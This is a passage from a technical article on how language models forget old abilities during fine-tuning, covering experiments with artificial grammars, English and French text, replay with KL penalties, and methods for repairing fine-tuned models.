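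Fast relearning can be misleading too, because the fine-tuned network still retains half of the grammar's rules. A network trained only on the kept rules would be a fairer baseline than a new one. The last checkpoint is close to such a network because it has lost its representations of the deleted rules, but it has also suppressed those rules more deeply than any earlier checkpoint.

According to *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026), studies have compared relearning with different baselines: the same learner's earlier progress, the learning of other associations, or a model that never saw the material. The measured relearning time also depends on the target accuracy. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes models that quickly regained most of their accuracy on removed data but took a long time to reach the original level. A target just below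 that level can therefore give a much shorter relearning time.

### Old rules in the prompt and new rules in the data

Kotha and colleagues found that changing the prompt can bring back some old skills, but it did not bring back the deleted rules when Luo and colleagues tried it. They gave their fine-tuned networks the first half of a sequence from the full grammar, in which about half of the rules were deleted ones, and let the networks write the second half. Nearly every rule within the second half was one that had been kept.

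This is unsurprising because the program chooses each grammar rule independently, so in pretraining a deleted rule in the first half never made another one more likely in the second. The network had no opportunity to learn that old patterns occur together, as they often do in ordinary text, where a page that starts in French usually continues in French. The experiment therefore does not rule out that old text in the prompt could revive old behaviour in a model trained on natural text.

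The networks could still parse the deleted rules in the prompt. They usually generated a second half that fitted the first under a kept rule. Much later in fine-tuning, the two halves often failed to fit together when the first half contained deleted rules, but almost never when it did not.

At the same stage, the share of deleted rules joining the two halves rose again. This could be a return of the old behaviour, but it would also happen by chance if the network no longer recognised the first half. Each symbol can form a valid pair with about six of the 24 possible second symbols, three under kept rules and three under deleted ones. Choosing the second symbol at random would therefore give a kept rule about one time in eight, a deleted rule equally often, and an invalid pair the rest of the time.

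So far, fine-tuning had only removed rules. In another experiment, the researchers replaced all the rules at one level with newly drawn ones and left the other levels unchanged. The network's loss rose to about the value expected of a network that had learned only the levels below the replaced one. The loss then fell in stages as the network learned the new rules and regained the levels above them. Recovery took longer when the replaced rules were lower in the hierarchy.

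In the small grammar, giving x, y and z new pairs of tokens would leave the rules for P, Q and R unchanged, but the network could not use those rules until it had relearned to recognise x, y and z. An ability can therefore fail because something it depends on has changed, and later return. The experiment does not show whether the network kept the upper rules throughout, because it could have relearned them from the new data, which still contained them. The probes measured only how well the network represented the new grammar.

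### English and French in alternating sentences

In their natural-language test, Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 34 million parameters on English and French. They collected about 420,000 web documents in each language, machine-translated every sentence into the other language, and then rebuilt each document, choosing the language of each sentence at random. A typical document had 18 sentences on one subject and changed language many times, so the model could learn to use a French sentence to predict an English one.

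After 100,000 steps of pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the model on documents entirely in English. They sampled 1,024 passages of 160 tokens from each checkpoint and classified every sentence as English or French. French disappeared from the outputs well before step 100 of fine-tuning. By that step, the model had trained on about 3.3 million tokens of English, a thousandth as much text as in pretraining.

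The classifier assigns each sentence to one language by adding up the evidence from all its tokens, so it cannot detect sentences that change language halfway, which were common in mT5's summaries after full tuning. The experiment therefore shows how quickly French sentences disappeared, but not whether the model wrote mixed ones along the way.

The researchers measured the representations by comparing the model's activations for a sentence before and after shuffling its middle words. If the activations become more similar, the model has become less sensitive to word order. For French, this similarity rose sharply only after step 100. French context also became less useful in the same period. Early in fine-tuning, a relevant French passage helped the model predict the next English sentence about as much as an English passage did. By the end, it helped little more than it would have for a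 model never trained on French.

In the grammar experiment, the old rules stayed hidden but intact for orders of magnitude longer than it took to suppress them. With natural language, French began to decline at around step 100, so a developer would have far less time to recover an old ability. The cause of the decline is also less certain. The results were similar without weight decay, which would have needed about 167,000 steps to have its full effect anyway. In the grammar experiment, the best evidence for noise was how the decay depended on the learning rate, but the researchers do not report this for French. English and French also share many tokens, so training on English might push the French representations in a consistent direction.

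The pattern was the same when the researchers fine-tuned the model on French instead, and when they replaced French with Turkish. Turkish grammar differs much more from English, so the result does not depend on the two languages having similar structure. *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (2025) also reports that when models were trained on one language and then another, loss on the first rose sharply after the switch. The rise in loss alone does not show whether the models lost the ability to process the first language or only became less likely to predict it.

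### How fast the lost language returns

Luo and colleagues retrained four checkpoints of the English-tuned model on mixed English and French text. The checkpoint from step 100 returned almost immediately to its original loss on French. Those from step 1,000 onwards took much longer, almost as long as a model that had only learned English. The English-only model still learned French faster than an untrained model, so part of any advantage the checkpoints have over an untrained model comes from knowing a related language.

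This is better evidence of lost knowledge than the relearning times for the grammar, because the English-only model is a fairer baseline than a new network and the loss excludes the first token of each French sentence. By the second token, the model had already seen which language the sentence was in, so its tendency not to start sentences in French could affect the result much less, though the model might still have been biased toward English words later in the sentence.

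"Almost as long" is still slightly shorter, so a small trace of French may remain. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces in speech recognition models, which turn recorded speech into text. They trained models on one language and then switched abruptly to another, to imitate children who are adopted abroad and forget their first language. After one model switched from German to French, its accuracy on German fell within 4,000 training steps to about what it would get by ignoring the sound.

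When Plantinga and colleagues later retrained this kind of model on German, it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a model that had learned only French, and in 12.8% fewer steps than one that had learned English before French. Most of the advantage therefore came from the earlier training in German rather than from having learned any other language first. An advantage of this size could easily be missed on a plot of relearning curves.

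The traces were strongest in the lowest four of the 12 layers that process the sound, and swapping these layers with those of a French-only model reduced the advantage the most. The comparison of normal and shuffled French sentences used only the activations after the last layer, so it could have missed traces in lower layers. In the speech models, the traces stopped fading after about 15,000 steps of training on the second language. The learning rate never decreased, so random drift alone should have continued to weaken them. Training on French may have preserved the traces because French uses many of the same basic sound features as German.

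Luo and colleagues also tested the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for writing program code. They fine-tuned both for 30,000 steps on about 835,000 Python files, each rewritten to use only one style of indentation or one way of inserting values into text, without changing what the programs did. The old styles disappeared from the outputs before the representations changed, but only "in limited cases". The evidence for a long delay between the two changes therefore comes mainly from the artificial grammar.

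## Large models: how much is forgotten and what replay prevents

Most of the models described so far were small or had been fine-tuned on data designed to expose forgetting. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 30 models, from families such as Qwen and Llama, before and after developers trained them further for practical purposes. The losses were mostly smaller than earlier research on forgetting had suggested, but an average score would have hidden many of them.

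### What an average score hides

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly before further training and 780 afterwards. Its accuracy falls by 2 percentage points whether it lost 20 correct answers and gained none, or lost 100 and gained 80. Harmon and colleagues argue that these cases differ because facts are not interchangeable, so learning the name of one US president does not make up for forgetting another's.

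They therefore compare the answers question by question. They measure forgetting as the share of questions that go from right to wrong, and what they call backward transfer as the share that go from wrong to right. In the second case above, these shares are 10% and 8%.

On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes come from guessing. A model that guesses among k options gets one question right for every k − 1 it gets wrong. If its accuracy is a, the share of questions it gets right by luck is therefore (1 − a) / (k − 1). The researchers multiply this share, measured before training, by the share of wrong answers afterwards, and subtract the result:

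F_true = F − (1 − a_before)(1 − a_after) / (k − 1)

With four options, the correction in the example is 0.2 · 0.22 / 3, or about 1.5%. The formula subtracts this from both forgetting and backward transfer, which lowers them to 8.5% and 6.5%.

This correction is probably too small. It assumes that questions a model guessed correctly before training are no more likely than other questions to go wrong afterwards, but a model that had to guess once will often have to guess again. Suppose a model knows 700 of 1,000 answers, guesses the rest, and learns and forgets nothing in training. It guesses 75 correctly before training. If it guesses afresh after training, about 56 of those go wrong, but the formula subtracts only 17, so the other 39 would count as forgotten. Harmon and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, so even an unchanged model could answer some questions differently on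 a second run. Testing each original model twice would show how often this happens.

Averaging over whole benchmarks can hide losses too. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, fine-tuned two models on seven tasks each and tested the 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 55 rose by at least 3 points and 30 fell by at least 3. Thirteen of the 14 models had at least one damaged score. One Qwen model fine-tuned on medical questions dropped from 93.0% to 1.1% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

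### Which training costs which abilities

Harmon and colleagues tested their models on 12 benchmarks. They divided these into nearly 100 subject areas, which they grouped into nine broader abilities. In the table, "reasoning training" means training a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, either from examples or by rewarding correct answers.

| Further training | Answers lost | Answers gained |
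|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a base model on code or mathematics | Few to moderate, across all abilities | Few |
| Instruction tuning | Few to moderate, with most in culture and knowledge | Moderate, mainly in mathematics |
| Reasoning training of a base model | Few in most areas, more in knowledge and most in culture | Moderate to many, mainly in mathematics and logic |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | Few | Few |
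| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | Varies between models | Varies between models |

Larger models generally forgot less. Among models trained on large reasoning datasets, the researchers found no single factor that explained the differences, though broader data may have helped. The OpenThinker models, trained on a mixture of subjects, lost a small to moderate number of correct answers and gained some. The OpenCodeReasoner models, trained on code, lost many and gained few.

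Some of these losses are due to the form of the answer. When the options were numbers, the code models sometimes gave the number instead of the letter the test required. Others put the answer inside Python code. In a supplementary test, a Qwen model specialised in code could answer a question about a US president and then continue with program code, mixing the two behaviours in one output. A grader that accepts only a letter marks such answers wrong even if the model knows the fact. Many of the gains probably have a similar cause, because base models often need carefully written prompts to show what they know. Question-level counts show where behaviour changed more precisely than averages do, but they can't distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge the model no longer expresses.

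### A penalty for changed predictions

Developers can reduce forgetting by including old predictions in the training objective. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, add a second loss, computed on replayed text:

L = L_new + λ · L_replay

L_new is the usual next-token loss on the new data, and λ sets how strongly training protects old behaviour. For L_replay, the researchers tried both the ordinary next-token loss and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy made before fine-tuning:

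KL(p_old ‖ p_new) = Σᵢ p_old(i) · ln(p_old(i) / p_new(i))

In the tea and coffee example, one training step changed the probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.32, 0.59 and 0.09, a divergence of about 0.18. The divergence would be zero if nothing had changed. Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation penalised changes in the model's predictions on the new training questions, while the penalty here applies to changes in its predictions on text that represents the old data.

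A language model can generate that text, so it need not come from the original dataset, because pretraining trains the model to imitate its training data. Marek and colleagues sample text from the frozen copy at temperature 1, starting from only a marker that identifies the dataset. On such text, the two replay losses push the model in the same direction on average, because if the old model gives "tea" a probability of 0.6, "tea" comes next in about 60% of samples. The KL penalty uses the 0.6 directly, which makes each training step less noisy.

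In a small test, the researchers trained a model with 2 million parameters on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. Ordinary training on each new task destroyed the earlier skills. The model kept all of them when it also trained on problems from the earlier tasks, generated by a frozen copy of itself.

A more realistic test used a model with 205 million parameters, pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and then fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. Ordinary fine-tuning improved the model's predictions of mathematical text but worsened its predictions of web text. LoRA learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning. The KL penalty, with λ at 10, caused the least forgetting, and it worked as well with generated text as with the original text. The next-token loss caused slightly more forgetting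 than the KL penalty.

### Replay in an instruction-tuned model

Developers usually train an instruction-tuned model to write replies, not the prompts that precede them, and it would be hard to collect prompts that cover everything the model learned in pretraining. But when Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the token that marks the beginning of a text, it wrote material much like pretraining data, including the title of a medical trial, an article about Cinderella and a Python program.

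They used this text while fine-tuning the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They also tried text from the dataset of another model, OLMo 3, because Llama's own pretraining data are not public. With either kind of text, the KL penalty almost eliminated the decline in average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. With the ordinary next-token loss on the OLMo text, the model forgot more than it did when fine-tuned on Verilog alone. This is probably because the next-token loss trains Llama to imitate OLMo's data, which is a second new dataset for it, whereas the KL penalty trains it to keep its own predictions on that text.

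All three tests are multiple-choice, and the average score could stay the same even if the model lost some correct answers and gained others, which are the changes Harmon and colleagues count. The tests also do not show whether replaying documents preserves abilities learned in instruction tuning, such as following a requested format or refusing harmful requests.

### English text in French training

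Xue and colleagues had already limited accidental translation in mT5 by mixing in a little multilingual text. In *Neutral Residues*, Signe Talla, Grave and Jégou (2025) varied the amount of old data while training a one-billion-parameter English model on French. They used adapters, small trainable blocks placed beside the frozen original layers. For English, they replayed Wikipedia articles but tested the model on biomedical texts, so the test measured more than retention of the kind of text replayed.

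| Share of English in training | English loss | French loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before French training | 0.663 | 1.175 |
| 0% | 0.720 | 0.810 |
| 1% | 0.707 | 0.810 |
| 10% | 0.687 | 0.812 |
| 50% | 0.683 | 0.828 |

The paper labels these values perplexity, but perplexity cannot be below 1, so they are probably a form of loss. Mixing in 10% English data removed more than half of the damage with almost no harm to French. Raising this to 50% helped English only a little more and slowed the learning of French. The original English model's layers stayed frozen throughout, so the damage came from what the adapters added to their outputs.

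The researchers' method, neutral residues, gives each adapter a gate and penalises its output on English text, so that the adapter outputs almost nothing unless the text is in the new language. With 10% English data, the English loss was 0.668, close to the original 0.663, and the French loss was 0.793. On Gemma, a model with 2 billion parameters, the method kept the average score on English benchmarks at about 53 and raised the French score from 44.6 to 48.2. Full fine-tuning raised the French score to 49.9 but lowered the English score to 49.8.

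In this experiment, the ordinary next-token loss on substitute text reduced forgetting, whereas in the Llama experiment it increased forgetting. The English model's original training data included some text from Wikimedia, and it was a base model, so it had no instruction tuning to disturb. Whether ordinary replay helps may therefore depend on how closely the replayed text matches what the model already predicts.

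### Room for new information

Replay cannot preserve everything if the model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model stores 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. A model with 6 million parameters could then hold 12 to 24 million bits, or at most 3 megabytes. The longer it trains on a large dataset, the more of that capacity it should use.

The researchers pretrained small models on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a KL penalty on English. One model, pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, learned Spanish without getting worse at English. That ratio is common when developers want the best model for a given training budget. Another model, pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter (100 billion tokens in total), got worse at English as it improved at Spanish. Changing the strength of the penalty only shifted the balance between the two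 languages.

With a weak penalty, all the models reached a set level of Spanish but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models still hadn't reached that level after 100 passes through the data. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less, with or without replay, but replay made much more difference than size.

Limited capacity explains these results well, but the researchers infer it from model size and training length without measuring how much each model had stored. Long pretraining may also make a model harder to change for reasons unrelated to capacity. Kaplan and colleagues' experiments with invented places showed that interference has other sources too.

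### Learning rate and length of pretraining

The learning rate can change how much a model forgets, even when the data and the starting model stay the same. Signe Talla and colleagues varied the learning rate while fine-tuning all the weights of their English model on a mixture of 90% French and 10% English. The last two columns give average benchmark scores.

| Learning rate | English loss | French loss | English score | French score |
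|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before French training | 0.663 | 1.175 | 47.0 | 32.9 |
| 0.00002 | 0.678 | 0.963 | 45.2 | 36.3 |
| 0.00005 | 0.705 | 0.840 | 44.4 | 41.1 |
| 0.0002 | 0.811 | 0.758 | 38.9 | 43.6 |
| 0.0005 | 0.874 | 0.757 | 36.0 | 42.5 |

Raising the learning rate from 0.0002 to 0.0005 made the models' English worse without improving their French. The comparison is less clear at low rates, because every run had 100,000 steps and the models trained at those rates forgot less English but also learned less French.

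Marek and colleagues removed this difference by training each of their small models until it reached the same loss on Spanish. A low learning rate in fine-tuning still reduced forgetting, and so did a high one in pretraining. Below a certain point, halving the fine-tuning rate doubled the number of steps and left forgetting unchanged. In Luo and colleagues' account, random drift should keep shrinking as the rate falls, even if training takes proportionally longer. The forgetting that remains at very low rates may therefore come from the part of the change that pushes the weights in a consistent direction.

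Replay reduced the need for such slow training. With old text in every batch, the models could use a high learning rate and learn Spanish in much less time, without the forgetting that this rate otherwise caused.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about both factors. According to *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Lin and colleagues (2026) found that smaller learning rates can reduce the damage from fine-tuning, and Springer and colleagues (2025) found that longer pretraining can make a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. Greater sensitivity and a lack of capacity would both make a heavily pretrained model forget more, but they suggest different remedies. Smaller or better directed weight changes could help a sensitive model, while a model that lacks capacity needs more parameters or has to give up some behaviours.

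### Training on the model's own answers

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers from a dataset, whereas in reinforcement learning it generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two methods on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, with the same prompts for both methods, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning used only a reward for correct answers, with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

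The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best combinations of new and old performance. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as the model improved at the new task. Supervised fine-tuning achieved similar improvements but lost much more of the old performance, especially in mathematics. The pattern was the same in a model that controls a simulated robot arm.

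To find out why, they used a task that has many correct solutions. A small network sees a handwritten digit and must name any even digit if it is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the original network gives "4" a probability of 0.4, "8" 0.1 and "9" 0.5. If we keep only the correct answers it generates, the probabilities become 0.8 for "4" and 0.2 for "8". A supervised dataset might instead label every picture of a 4 as "8". Both solutions are always correct, but the second is much further from the original network. The KL divergence from the new probabilities to the old ones is 2.30, compared with 0.69 for the first.

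Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning finds the correct solution with the smallest such divergence. In the digit experiment, a curve fitted to the divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about a separate task, recognising clothes. Measures of how far the weights or activations had moved explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, the divergence explained 71%. The 96% and 71% figures use the KL divergence in the direction given earlier, from old to new. The proof concerns the reverse direction, which explained 93% in the digit experiment.

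The source of the training answers affected forgetting more than the use of negative examples did. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers and also lowers the probability of wrong ones, and either could have explained its advantage. When the researchers trained the model only on its own correct answers, it forgot about as little as with reinforcement learning. Training on both correct and incorrect answers from outside sources gave results like those of supervised fine-tuning.

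### Does supervised fine-tuning have to harm old abilities?

Shenfeld and colleagues write that supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on new tasks only by sacrificing earlier knowledge. Their digit experiment shows that how much is forgotten depends on the answers in the dataset. When they used supervised training on the correct labels they had calculated would change the network least, it forgot less than with reinforcement learning. Nobody can calculate such labels for an ordinary language task, but training on answers close to what the model would already write might also reduce forgetting.

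Harmon and colleagues saw so little difference between the two methods that they grouped them together, but they compared existing models, which differed in their data and in how much they had improved. Shenfeld and colleagues controlled the prompts and compared models at equal performance on the new task, so their study is better evidence about the training methods. The survey by Harmon and colleagues is still better evidence about the losses that users of existing models are likely to see.

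Marek and colleagues argue that forgetting is avoidable if the model has spare capacity and the objective protects its old predictions. In their main experiments, which used supervised training, replay nearly eliminated forgetting. This result also limits how generally the divergence on the new task can predict forgetting, because a model trained with replay can change its predictions on Spanish a great deal and still keep its predictions on English. Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with invented places suggests the same limit. The model learned the realistic names and the random identifiers equally well, presumably with similar changes to its answers, but forgot far more after learning the realistic names. The divergence may predict forgetting best when the old and new data stay the same and only the training method varies.

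### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

Abro and Tahir try to undo the damage using only the weights before and after fine-tuning, with no further training or data. For each weight matrix, they split the change into rank-one pieces and discard the small ones. The idea is that the new task produces a few large, structured changes, while noise from the random choice of training examples spreads over many small ones. For a square matrix, the method keeps only pieces more than about 2.9 times as large as the median piece. It then adds the pieces it keeps to the original weights.

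On the 30 damaged scores, this method recovered 80.9% of the loss on average, and the models kept 97.3% of their performance on the task they had been fine-tuned for. The GSM8K score that had fallen to 1.1% would be back at about 82%. The method also restored some refusals of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on a commonsense test had lowered a Llama model's refusal rate from 88.0% to 75.5%, and the method raised it to 84.0%.

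Averaging the old and new weights recovered 76.3% of the loss, nearly as much as the spectral method, so most of the recovery may come simply from moving back towards the original model. The spectral method had a clearer advantage on the 55 scores that fine-tuning had improved, where it kept 73.1% of the gains, compared with 55.8% for averaging. Palit and colleagues recovered old facts by removing the largest piece of the weight change, the kind of piece that Abro and Tahir keep, so the size of a piece does not reliably show whether it is harmful.

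Averaging also fails for some models. Harmon and colleagues mixed the weights of a code model and a reasoning model with those of their respective starting points. Even a small share of the old weights made both models perform worse, and the reasoning model declined severely. The researchers suggest that these models had moved too far from their starting points for averaging to work.

A successful repair by Abro and Tahir's method shows that much of the damage and much of the new skill lie in different parts of the change fine-tuning made to the weights. It does not show that the old ability was still in the fine-tuned weights, because the method starts from the original weights, which had that ability. Discarding the whole change would restore every old score, even if fine-tuning had erased the ability completely.

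HyperRepair leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and adds a small side network. This network takes the model's activations as input and corrects the final activations before the model turns them into logits. A gate scales the correction based on the prompt, so that it applies to general questions but not to questions from the new domain. Tang and colleagues first trained side networks for several fine-tuned models on general questions and answers. They then trained another network to generate a side network for another fine-tuned model, using the differences between that model's activations and the original model's on 150 general prompts.

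They tested the correction on versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B that they had fine-tuned with LoRA. Fine-tuning had lowered the average score on 15 general benchmarks to about 82% of the original models' score, and the correction raised it to 93.4%. The corrected models kept 99.5% of their score in the new domain. Removing the gate, so that the correction applied to every prompt, raised the general score further but interfered with the new behaviour and lowered the domain score.

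This is better evidence that abilities survived, because the side network has only about 0.13% as many parameters as the model. After the Qwen model learned to classify contract clauses, its score on a set of difficult mathematics problems fell from 39.3% to 3.6%. The repair raised it to 39.4%. A network with fewer than 10 million parameters could hardly have solved that many problems by itself, so the fine-tuned model must have kept most of its mathematical ability. This is less surprising given that LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only the weights it adds.

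However, some of the improvement must be new learning, because the same Qwen model scored 51.4% on one multiple-choice benchmark originally, 53.8% after fine-tuning and 65.4% after the repair. A single side network shared by all the Qwen models also produced about 70% of the average gain. This could mean that different kinds of fine-tuning cause similar damage, or that the models all learned the same useful habits for answering the benchmarks. Training a side network for the original, undamaged model would show how much of the gain comes from learning such habits.
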